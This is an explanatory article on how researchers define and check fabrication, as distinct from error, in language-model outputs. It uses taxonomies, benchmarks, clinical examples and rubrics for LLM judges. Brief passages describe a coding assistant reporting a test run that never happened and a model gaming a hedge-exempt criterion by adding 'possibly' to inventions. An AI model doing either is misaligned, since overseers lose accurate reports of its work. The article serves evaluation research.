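# Non-fabrication checks: telling invented content from inaccurate or unsupported content in AI outputs

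## What fabrication means and how it differs from other errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not they have any information to base it on. Some of that text is pure invention, such as a court case that no court heard or a lab result from a test that nobody ran. A non-fabrication check tests whether an output contains this kind of invention, which is a separate question from whether the output is accurate. A person or a program can run the check. If the program is a language model that grades text against a written criterion, researchers call it a judge.

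"Non-fabrication check" has no agreed definition, and "fabrication" has several. In the narrow sense that justifies a separate check, fabrication means presenting a specific item (an entity, source, quotation, figure, event or action) as fact when no such item exists in the world or in the record it supposedly comes from. A factual error is a false statement about something that does exist. Someone who reads that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 can look up the battle and correct the date. Someone who reads about an invented battle may search for a long time before concluding that it never happened, because a failed search could also mean that the sources they checked were incomplete.

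Accuracy-based scoring, the familiar way to grade a model, compares its output with a reference answer, a list of expected facts or known truths. Other tests check grounding, the relation between a claim (one checkable statement from the output) and the evidence that should support it. A claim is unsupported if the evidence at hand neither establishes nor refutes it, and it may well be true. Researchers have used "hallucination" for failures of accuracy, failures of grounding, and invention.

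### What "hallucination" has covered

The word "hallucination" was originally close to praise. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) trace it to computer vision, where it described programs that sharpened images by filling in plausible detail. Machine translation researchers later used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025).

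The best-known division of hallucination into types comes from work on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document and extrinsic if it added material from outside. Later surveys repeat Ji and colleagues' version, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. In their example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Giving the year as 2021 in a summary would be an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would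 be extrinsic, since the article neither confirms nor denies it.

A reader can't tell from the label "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" whether anything was invented. One article used by Maynez and colleagues reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary referred to "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and to the 2016 election. Neither the name nor the year appears in the article, so both are extrinsic. The year is correct, but there is no Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin. Another system made an intrinsic error, giving a real person the wrong history by calling Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, a former mayor of London.

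How much of the added material is true depends a lot on how one counts. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators read summaries that four systems and the BBC's own journalists had written of 500 BBC articles. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 76.9% of those by the journalists, who knew things they had not put in the articles. Over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung got a very different result from the same collection of articles in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by a newer model, and found that 15.5% were unsupported but true and 14.8% were unsupported and not factual.

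Part of that gap probably comes from what each study counted. The annotators in the 2020 study judged whole summaries and accepted one as factual only if they found evidence for everything in it, so one wrong name was enough to fail a summary whose other details were true. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. Their "not factual" label also covered items that a web search neither confirmed nor contradicted, so even their figures do not isolate invention. Still, if everything missing from the source were treated as invented, about half of the unsupported items in their data would be wrongly labeled as fabricated.

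The meaning of the word then changed again with chatbots, because people often ask them questions without supplying a document for the answer to be faithful to. By 2023, according to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), work on large language models used "hallucination" only for non-factual statements and unverifiable inventions. The term now included false statements about the world and no longer included true information added to a source.

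The older sense of hallucination is still used when a model works from a document, and an answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a model that is given a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who studies question answering might not.

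The meaning of "hallucination" is still shifting, and two papers published a month apart in 2026 define it incompatibly. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data does not support. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a wrong answer given with confidence, which excludes any answer in which the model expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". Changing the term would not help much if "fabrication" then had to cover the same mixture of errors.

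### The taxonomy of Huang and colleagues

The survey that comes closest to giving invention a place of its own is by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which first circulated in 2023. It has two main branches. Faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's instruction, from the supplied context or from its own logic, as when a user asks for a question to be put into Spanish and the model answers the question instead. Factuality hallucination is output that departs from real-world facts, and it divides again:

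- **Factual contradiction** concerns things that one can trace to real-world information but that the model gets wrong. The mistake may lie in the entity (Thomas Edison as inventor of the telephone) or in the relation between entities (Edison as inventor of the light bulb, which he improved).
- **Factual fabrication** concerns statements that one cannot verify against established knowledge. In the survey's example, a model claims that the construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. No such animal ever existed.

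The tiger is a fabrication by any definition, but Huang and colleagues' category is broader than the narrow definition. It also includes what they call overclaims, such as the statement that people widely recognize the Eiffel Tower as the start of the global green architecture movement. The tower and the movement both exist, but the statement exaggerates. "Unverifiable" is also a looser test than "non-existent", since a true statement that nobody has documented can meet it. A count of factual fabrications under this scheme will therefore tend to be higher than a count of invented things.

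Later schemes define fabrication more narrowly. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy with detection models built on it, keeps the split between contradiction and fabrication, and separates invented entities from fabrications that introduce no new entity. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates incorrect facts from fabricated entities and information, and puts non-existent court cases and invented research citations in the second category. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a health-care tutorial, similarly uses "fabrication" for non-existent facts and "falsification" for distorted ones. The exact boundary is still disputed, but most cases fall clearly on one side of it.

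### A worked example

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with high blood pressure and writes a short note that lists lisinopril 10 mg and a blood pressure of 142/88. Nobody orders a blood test. A language model then summarizes the note, and five things in its summary need checking. The support check in the table uses only the doctor's note as evidence.

| Item in the summary | What it is | Accuracy check | Support check | Non-fabrication check |
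|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril 20 mg | Factual error | Wrong | Contradicted | Pass |
| A potassium result | Fabrication | Wrong, or never scored | Not in the note | Fail |
| Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor (a class of blood-pressure drug) | True, from outside the note | Correct | Not in the note | Pass |
| Salt intake is the likely cause | Unsupported inference | Undecided | Not in the note | Pass |
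| A non-existent study, cited to show that lisinopril lowers blood pressure | Fabrication | Correct, if only the statement counts | Not in the note | Fail |

The support check returns the same verdict on four of the five items, although one is a harmless piece of pharmacology, one is a guess and two are inventions. Accuracy-based scoring can miss both inventions. If the scorer works from a list of expected facts (drug, dose, blood pressure), the invented potassium result goes unchecked because potassium isn't on the list. The invented study is cited to support a true statement, so a scorer who looks only at the statement will mark it correct.

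The non-fabrication check catches both inventions but passes the doubled dose, which could be the most dangerous item in the summary, so it cannot replace an accuracy check. It also needs evidence that the other two checks may never use. The note alone cannot establish that no laboratory measured the patient's potassium. Someone has to look at the laboratory record to check that, and search the medical literature to check the study.

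Small changes would move an item from one row to another. If the doctor had written no dose at all, the 20 mg would be an invented figure. If the summary had stated that the patient reported a salty diet, that conversation would be invented. If it had cited a real study that contains nothing about lisinopril, that would be misattribution, which means citing a real source for a claim it does not contain. If the model had written that it could find no potassium result, that would be an abstention, a statement that it does not know or cannot find something, and a non-fabrication check would not flag it.

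Liu and colleagues offer a way to explain why the columns differ. They argue that every test for hallucination assumes a reference world (whatever the tester treats as true), a view (the part of that world relevant to the input) and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Given these, each claim counts as true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim counts as false. The reference world for the support check is only the note, while the one for the accuracy check includes pharmacology and the patient's actual prescription.

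Their definition also misses some invented content. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. They score that claim as unknown because the reference contains no population for it to contradict. The claim would fail a non-fabrication check. Invented details often have no true value to be compared with.

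### What a single hallucination rate leaves out

Published figures seldom separate the categories in that table. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery after a stroke, and gives hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four models. Errors about which side the vessel was on made up 44.74% of the hallucinations. These resemble the wrong dose in the clinic note, because the vessel is real but a detail is wrong. The same rate also includes a model's description of an artery that the report never mentioned, which is closer to the potassium result. A hospital choosing between those models would want to know how many errors are of each kind, because a reader can catch a wrong side by comparing it with the report but has to search the report to discover that an artery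 was never mentioned.

Finer categories do not always separate fabrication from other errors. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* breaks medical hallucination into seven types, but one covers citations that are "incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated", and another combines neglect, distortion and fabrication of the supplied context. Differing definitions also make it hard to combine results across studies. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not pool the numbers from its 21 sources, in part because they defined hallucination differently. Of the 11 studies in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, only two measured hallucinations or errors, and their results are not comparable. One counted hallucinated scores on a standard memory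 test, 3 from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2, and the other counted fabricated responses to caregivers' questions and found none in 60.

Kim and colleagues found the same habit outside medicine. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and concluded that most measure "one undifferentiated error rate". Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

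A score that combines several measures can even rate a person who invented nothing as hallucinating more than a model. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) notes that the field has not settled on a "single operational definition". The researchers put 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had a political consultant and a physician answer the ones in their own fields. They then combined a set of automatic measures into a total hallucination score. The physician scored considerably worse than the model. His answers contained about three times as many factual claims by the scorer's measure (14.93 against 4.97) and cited no sources. When the researchers pressed him for what he would cite, he replied "med school". He had not made anything up, and his score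 reflected the way he talks to patients.

As a remedy, Norman and colleagues propose benchmarks that developers can rerun, anyone can inspect, and domain experts help build from the start. An expert would certainly have noticed that the medical score was absurd. But Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers incoherent, incorrect and unverified statements alike, provided the model states them without qualification. An expert who applied it to the clinic summary would label the doubled dose, the potassium result and the non-existent study all as hallucinations. Read strictly, the definition would also cover the remark about ACE inhibitors, which is true but cites no source.

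## Where the boundary of fabrication lies

Suppose a chatbot tells a lawyer that an appeals court ruled on her exact question in 1998. She could look for the ruling in the court's records, or search more widely for anything that supports the claim, such as a textbook or a news report. If the chatbot's company let her, she could also try to find out where the claim came from. These searches often lead to the same answer. When they don't, whether the chatbot fabricated the ruling depends on how she defines fabrication.

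Under an existence definition, which is the narrow sense of fabrication, an item is fabricated if no such item exists. Under an evidence definition, it is fabricated if nothing accessible supports it. Under an origin definition, it is fabricated if the model produced it without drawing on anything in its training or in the conversation. All three definitions apply only to what the model presents as fact.

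### Missing evidence depends on the search

The evidence definition, which is close to Huang and colleagues' category of factual fabrication, is the easiest to apply because the checker needs no access to the model and never has to prove that something does not exist. But the verdict depends on the search. If the lawyer's library subscribes to a larger database and the ruling turns up there, it no longer counts as a fabrication, even though the court's records and the chatbot's answer have not changed.

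Failed searches are common enough to matter. For *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people check 500 claims that an automatic system had compared with Wikipedia. The system's search had missed the relevant passage 15.4% of the time, and Wikipedia could not settle 5% of the claims. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which presents another set of tests, describes an earlier fact-checking program that reads only the snippets a search engine returns. The program can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the supporting passage is in a table or a footnote further down the page.

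### Training data as the standard

Bang and colleagues argue in detail for judging a model's output against what the model had access to, though they write about hallucination rather than fabrication. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the user's input, and factuality as correctness measured against established sources outside the model.

Bang and colleagues start from how the meaning of "hallucination" changed with chatbots. Because there was no source document to compare an answer with, later surveys, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used real-world facts instead. Bang and colleagues think the training data is closer to a source document, since the model learned from it. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the user's input. An extrinsic one is inconsistent with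 the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

Bang and colleagues also point out that facts about the world change and that people dispute some of them, so it can be hard to settle on a standard outside the model. Their examples concern the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ended in 2023 would presumably name the Tokyo Games, which became the wrong answer when Paris hosted the Games in 2024. The model would have reported what it had learned without inventing anything, and they would call its answer a factual error, not a hallucination.

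Distinguishing invented content from inaccurate or unsupported content is useful in practice because they have different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but teaches it no facts. Supplying it with retrieved documents gives it more facts, though someone may still have to check the results by hand.

On this view, an output can be false without being a hallucination, as with outdated answers and popular misconceptions that a model has picked up from its training data. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions about such misconceptions, as mainly a test of factuality. A correct answer can also be a hallucination if it departs from the input. This happens when a user asks for an answer based on a passage that contains a mistake, and the model gives the correct answer from memory instead.

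The separation is useful, but consistency with the training data is a generous standard, because it requires only that an output agree with the data, not that the model drew on the data to produce it. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement, even a controversial one, as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Large models learn from much of the web, which probably contains every common mistake. If one page in the training data put the Battle of Hastings in 1067, a model that gave the same year would not be hallucinating by this standard, even if it had retained nothing from that page and had guessed.

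The standard is also hard to apply because training data is vast and companies often keep it private. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia as a stand-in, reasoning that the major models have trained on it. For questions outside every model's training data, they ask about animals and products that do not exist. This tests whether the subject of an answer exists rather than whether the content came from the training data.

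### What the model has retained

Fan and colleagues judge outputs against the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model retains, instead of against the training data. They describe in-parameter hallucination as output inconsistent with the information in the parameters, and in-context hallucination as output not grounded in the supplied documents. Under their own definition, an output is a hallucination if neither the parameters nor the documents support it. They exclude wrong answers caused by stale or skewed training data, by a search tool that fetched irrelevant documents, or by bad reasoning, as when a model claims that 1 + 1 = 3.

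Fan and colleagues present their definition as in line with HalluLens, and the two usually agree, but they differ when a model has not retained a fact from its training data. Suppose the population of a small village appeared once in the training data and left no trace in the parameters. If the model correctly guesses the figure, its answer is consistent with the training data, but nothing in the parameters supports it. The parameter standard is closer to what people usually mean by making something up. It is also harder to apply, because a company can search its training data for the village's name but has no comparable way to look up a fact in a model's parameters.

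Fan and colleagues point out that a claim that conflicts with a Wikipedia article may still agree with another page the model learned from. They instead have the model cite its sources and quote them word for word. If a checker finds the source and it contains the quotation, they take that as evidence that the model was drawing on that document. If nobody can find the source, they count the reference as a hallucination.

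A verified quotation is good evidence of origin, since a model is unlikely to produce the exact wording of a long passage by chance. A failed search for a source is weaker evidence of origin, because the model may have garbled the title of a real paper. The failed search does suggest that no source of that name exists. For programming questions, where models are less likely to cite sources, Fan and colleagues test existence directly. One of their examples is a call to read_jsonl, a function that does not exist in the data library pandas. Like Bang and colleagues, they define hallucination by origin and then rely partly on existence to detect it.

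### Cases that divide the definitions

The definitions give different verdicts on a lucky guess, a falsehood learned from someone else, and a wrong date.

| Output | Existence | Evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess that turns out to be true | Not fabrication | Not fabrication, once someone finds support | Fabrication |
| A fake disease learned from planted papers | Fabrication | Not fabrication, until someone exposes the papers | Not fabrication |
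| A wrong date for a real event | Usually not fabrication | Fabrication, unless contradicted claims count separately | Depends on how the model arrived at it |

Suppose a user asks where a little-known chemist was born. The model has no information about the chemist's birthplace, but it answers Vienna because many chemists with similar names came from there. A parish register later confirms this lucky guess. The user needs no correction, but someone deciding whether to trust the model's answers about the next hundred chemists has more reason to worry, because a model that fills gaps this way will often be wrong. Checking those hundred answers for accuracy would expose the habit, but checking the Vienna answer alone could not.

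Reports of actions are easier to judge. Suppose a coding assistant says it ran a program's tests and they passed, when it ran nothing but the tests would have passed. The assistant is right about the program by luck, but it reported a test run that never happened, and anyone who checks the log can discover that.

Bixonimania is the opposite case, a falsehood that the model did not invent. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made up the condition, in which too much screen light supposedly causes sore eyes and darkens the skin around them. In 2024 the team posted two papers about it on a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review. The papers contained plenty of clues that the condition was fake, including a lead author at a nonexistent university and acknowledgements thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy. Scientific American's *This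 researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots described the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* treats the episode as a sign of how vulnerable chatbots and their users are to even obvious misinformation.

The disease does not exist, so a chatbot that presents it as real fails the check under the existence definition. Under the origin definition, it is a factual error because the chatbots took it from material that people had put online, and Bang and colleagues would classify it the same way. Under the evidence definition, the verdict changes over time. While the papers were available, anyone who searched for the disease would find apparent support for it, and a peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited one of them. The journal later retracted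 the article.

The existence definition suits anyone checking health advice, because a patient needs the same warning whoever invented the disease. A developer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know where the false information came from. Training the chatbot to decline when it has no information would not have helped here, because it had bad information. One answer could also repeat the planted claims and add a figure the chatbot invented itself, such as a number of yearly cases that appeared nowhere in the planted material.

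A workable limit on the existence definition is to ask whether a claim gets a true value wrong. If a model dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, that is an error, because the battle has a correct date. If it dates a meeting that never happened, there is no correct date, so the model has invented the date as well as the meeting. Without this limit, someone could call 1067 an invented date because no Battle of Hastings took place that year. The definition would then cover every false statement, since each one describes a state of affairs that does not exist.

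The boundary between fabrication and error is not always clear, especially in citations. A reference with the right authors and title but the wrong year describes a real paper inaccurately, while one that credits a real researcher with a title nobody ever published describes an invented paper. Some references fall in between, with a title that resembles a real one and a list of authors that partly matches. A checker can ask whether the details identify one real paper, but two careful people could still disagree.

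The wrong date is also a problem for the other definitions. Read literally, the evidence definition makes 1067 a fabrication because nothing supports it. Huang and colleagues avoid this by putting contradicted claims in a separate category. Under the origin definition, the classification depends on whether the model repeated someone's misprint, garbled a date it had learned, or filled in a likely year, but the reader sees the same date in each case.

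Fiction tests the condition that the definitions share, because a writer who asks for a detective story wants the model to make things up. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates creativity from hallucination because creativity does not inherently violate accuracy.

A fictional detective is no more real in a story than in a news report. The difference is whether the model presents him as real. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that shows up in the output. Under their definition, the story could count as the world, and the model would go wrong only if it contradicted the story, for instance by moving the detective to a new address without explanation.

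Whether invented text counts as fabrication can depend on how someone uses it. If a shop owner asks a model for a sample customer review to fill a space on a draft web page, the model that writes it has presented nothing as fact. If the owner then publishes it under a customer's name, the owner has fabricated a review. If a reader asks whether an invented court case in a story really happened and the model says it did, that answer is a fabrication.

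### Whether fabrication requires intent

The US rules on scientific misconduct define fabrication without mentioning a state of mind, although in everyday speech, accusing people of fabricating something usually means accusing them of lying. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a Department of Health and Human Services regulation also known as 42 CFR Part 93, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Its definition of falsification doesn't mention a state of mind either. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, such that the research record misrepresents the research.

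To find that a researcher committed misconduct, an institution has to show that misconduct is more likely than not, that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice, and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It does not have to prove that the researcher wanted to deceive anyone. Acting knowingly means being aware of the act, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest error is not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of "honest error" but dropped it after commenters objected that it did not make the regulation clearer.

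A researcher who types placeholder numbers into a table while drafting and forgets to replace them may have made an honest mistake, even though the published numbers come from no experiment. A non-fabrication check would fail the table whether or not the mistake was honest. Judging the researcher is a separate task, and *Honest Error* (2025), guidance from the HHS Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, describes how to do it. Investigators should compare her explanation with the laboratory records, look for similar problems in her other papers and grant applications, and ask whether such a mistake is scientifically plausible. They could check whether most of the errors favored her hypothesis. It also matters whether she took reasonable steps to correct the data.

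Some of this carries over to models, since a developer can read logs and look for patterns across thousands of outputs. But researchers have no agreed test for whether a model "knows" that it is making something up, so a check that required one could seldom be completed. Leaving intent out of the definition does not excuse the people involved. A scientist who knows that models invent things and publishes a model's invented results might well fit the regulation's description of recklessness.

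Confabulation is the medical term for invention without intent. It is a memory error, common in Korsakoff's syndrome and some dementias, in which patients produce false memories and believe them. Their accounts are usually coherent, and they can remain confident when shown contrary evidence. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome are prone to confabulate when the right answer would be "I don't know".

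Kim and colleagues divide hallucination into two subtypes, "confabulation" and "semantic illusion". They also complain that researchers rarely check whether a model still gives a wrong answer when the question is reworded before they try to add knowledge to the model. If rewording alone produces the right answer, the model probably had the knowledge already.

"Confabulation" describes what chatbots do better than "lying" does, but it would not settle where fabrication ends, because clinicians use the term for distorted memories as well as invented ones. A patient who remembers a real visit from her daughter but thinks it happened yesterday instead of last month may be confabulating. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have the date wrong but would not have invented the visit. The term also describes how a statement arose, which an outsider can rarely determine.

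### Matching the definition to the check

Nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a model learned it or made it up. The guess about Vienna would read just like a fact the model had learned. The model's behavior can offer clues, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked again, but these are indirect and require access to the model.

Existence is often easier to check. Courts keep dockets, libraries keep catalogs, programming languages have public package indexes, and software can log every action an AI system takes. If such a record is nearly complete, an item missing from it almost certainly does not exist. Under the misconduct regulation, missing records behind a disputed result are also evidence of misconduct if the researcher claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

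Some things, such as proverbs, have no complete register to check against. A proverb exists because people use it, and no catalog lists everything people say. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, covers cases in which a model makes up a saying or accepts a made-up one as genuine. According to the paper, outside fact-checking cannot reliably catch these errors, and recognizing them takes knowledge of the language and culture.

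The existence definition therefore suits checks on citations, quotations, software packages and reported actions, where a checker can consult a catalog, the quoted text or a log. The evidence definition suits open-ended claims that no single register covers. A checker who finds no support for such a claim can only report that and say where they looked, since a later search may succeed. The origin definition is most useful to developers, who can inspect the training data, question the model repeatedly, and choose between teaching it to decline and giving it better sources. A judge that sees only the output cannot consult a docket, log or training data, so it can rely only on what it has already learned, whichever definition its criterion uses.

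## How a fabrication criterion is written and how well judges apply it

Whoever writes a fabrication criterion has to decide what the judge reads, what it compares the text with, which errors it ignores, how it treats a model that expresses doubt, and what kind of score it returns. Researchers have made these decisions differently, so two judges that both report on fabrication may be measuring different things, and their figures may not be comparable.

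### What the judge reads and compares

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote a fabrication criterion for chatbot answers and measured how well six models applied it as judges. Each judge receives a question and its answer, and returns one verdict on the whole answer. The verdict is yes if the answer presents at least one fabricated claim as established fact. Fabricated claims include invented entities, events, sources, studies and quotations, and any concrete claim that reliable sources can't substantiate. They also include overclaims, which are disputed, speculative or exaggerated opinions presented as settled.

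The definition is this broad because the researchers followed the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues. Some answers in the researchers' test data would also fail under the narrow definition. One, to a question about important 20th-century inventions, lists the airplane, the automobile and a "chromoflare device" that never existed.

A single verdict per answer is easy to collect but loses information. An answer with one invented quotation gets the same verdict as an entirely invented answer, and a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one. The judge also doesn't have to identify which claim it judged to be invented, so it can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

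The criterion mentions "available reliable sources", but the judges in the study received only the question and the answer. They had to rely on what they had already learned, so they may not have been able to tell a real but obscure study from an invented one.

The comparison is easier when the judge has a source document. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 192,000 summaries of hospital admission notes and used Phi-4, a mid-sized Microsoft language model, to grade them. The judge receives both the original note and the summary. Under the fabrication criterion, it penalizes only content that it cannot trace to the note or reasonably infer from it.

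Two lists in the prompt settle many of the cases that "reasonably infer" would leave open. The judge should not penalize reasonable clinical interpretations, standard medical terms for conditions in the note, or a severity that matches the recorded findings. It should penalize medical conditions and treatments that are not in the note, invented test results, vital signs or patient history, and definite statements about prognosis that the note does not support. In the earlier clinic example, the guess that salt intake caused the high blood pressure might well pass as an interpretation, but the potassium result would not pass even if a laboratory had measured it, because the judge sees only the note.

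### Keeping ordinary errors out

A fabrication criterion that covers every false statement is just an accuracy check. Liu, Xue and colleagues try to prevent this with a clause that excludes a wrong entity, attribute, relation, date or number if the error "solely contradicts an established fact". A judge that followed the clause would pass an answer that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067.

The word "solely" limits what the clause protects. If the answer also gave an exact death toll, for which no reliable source exists, the clause would not protect that number, because the number contradicts nothing.

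Oss Boll and colleagues include no such clause. They restrict the judge to content that is "completely fabricated or invented", which probably lets most wrong details through, but they also tell it to penalize measurements that are not in the note. These instructions can conflict. If the note records a blood pressure of 142/88 and the summary gives 124/88, one judge could treat this as a miscopied reading and another as a measurement that is not in the note. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) handles such cases by separating details that a model added from details that it miscopied.

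Some purposes may not require separating invented from inaccurate content. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models write second opinions on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They graded each opinion from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. Invented patient facts and serious distortions of real ones both count against factual correctness. A doctor who might act on a second opinion has good reason to worry about both, but a low factual correctness score doesn't show which one occurred.

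The definition of fabrication can also vary within a single study. Oss Boll and colleagues asked two clinicians to compare pairs of summaries for 18 admission notes. For fabrication, the clinicians had to choose the summary with fewer "factual errors, made-up information, or hallucinations". They were therefore assessing both accuracy and invention, while the judge was supposed to score only invention.

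This makes it hard to use the clinicians' answers to validate the judge. The judge and the clinicians both ranked the shortest summaries best on fabrication, but they disagreed about the order of the other two kinds. The clinicians' preferences were close to even, at 7 to 5 in two comparisons and 6 to 6 in the third, and none was statistically significant. The study's overall correlation of 0.67 between the judge's rankings and the clinicians' is weak evidence about fabrication because it also covers relevance and usefulness for clinical decisions.

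### Answers that express doubt

Some criteria count a wrong answer as a hallucination even when the model adds that it isn't sure, and others don't. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used both policies at once. Teams built programs to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, and the organizers supplied data from two human-labeled collections.

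For the first collection, HalluScore, two annotators labeled 14,059 answers that 17 models gave to 827 questions. They marked an answer as a hallucination if it presented an unsupported or fabricated claim as fact. If a wrong answer came with hesitation or an admission such as "I don't know", they classed it as an error instead. Kim and colleagues similarly reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers given with confidence.

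The annotators seem to have found the rule easy to apply. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when two people always agree, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. But they had verified answers and supporting evidence, which a judge often lacks.

A fabrication criterion can reasonably exempt answers that express doubt, because the warning gives the reader a chance to check. But the exemption also lets a model invent things as long as it hedges. For example, a model might write that it isn't certain but believes a 2019 trial settled the question. If no such trial took place, the reader may still waste time looking for it. And if a developer trained a model using this criterion, the model could improve its score by adding "possibly" to invented claims.

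Bokov and colleagues have a narrower exemption, excusing a fact absent from the case only if the model labels it as a hypothesis. A general disclaimer at the end of a report would presumably not be enough. That fits the task, because a doctor giving a second opinion has to suggest unconfirmed diagnoses. Liu, Xue and colleagues count only claims that an answer presents as established fact. This implies an exemption for hedged claims, but the judge has to decide how much doubt an answer must express.

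The second collection in the Arabic competition, HalluTruthQA, has no exemption. It contains 4,000 answers, and its annotators marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading or contextually inconsistent claim. They read the whole answer, and marked it as hallucinated even if the main conclusion was right but a date, quotation or citation was wrong.

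HalluTruthQA's annotators agreed more on whether an answer was hallucinated than on the type of hallucination. Kappa was high for all three judgments: 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the detailed type.

In the part of the competition that tested detectors on new questions, the training and development data came from both collections, but the final test used only HalluScore. The winning team scored 94 on the development data and 77 on the test. The score is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random clean one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to HalluScore's questions, which its designers selected because they reliably made models hallucinate. The change of definition may also have contributed, because a detector that had learned from HalluTruthQA to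 flag every wrong answer would raise false alarms on hedged wrong answers in HalluScore.

### Turning a verdict into a score

A yes-or-no result is the simplest to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish an invented middle initial from an invented tumor. Oss Boll and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 that reflects both the number of fabrications in a summary of a clinical note and their seriousness. A summary with no fabrication gets a 5. Scores in the fours mean one or two minor details stretch the note slightly, and scores in the threes mean a few statements have no basis in the note but don't change the clinical picture much. Below 2, the summary contains critical fabrications that misrepresent the patient's condition.

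The three kinds of summary scored an average of 3.70, 3.75 and 3.92. The researchers describe the results as ranging from "adequate" to "very good". Under their rubric, though, a score in the threes means that the summary contains a few statements with no basis in the note, and many doctors would not call such a summary adequate.

The scores may also exaggerate the problem. Each score is an average weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each possible digit, rather than the number the judge writes. If p(a) is the probability of the digit a before the decimal point and p(b) the probability of the digit b after it, the score is the sum of p(a) × p(b) × (the number a.b), divided by the sum of p(a) × p(b). A judge that splits its probability evenly between 5.0 and 3.0 therefore produces a 4.0. That score stands for one or two small overextensions, while a 5.0 stands for none and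 a 3.0 for several unsupported statements. An average near 3.8 could come from many summaries with small inventions, or from a judge that often split its probability between different scores. A plain count of invented statements would be easier to interpret, though the judge would have to find every one of them.

Bokov and colleagues give a report 0 for factual correctness if it contains an invented, clinically significant fact. If the differential diagnosis, final conclusion or management plan rests on that fact, they also cap the score for that criterion at 1. They do this so that coherent reasoning and neat formatting can't compensate for a critical fabrication.

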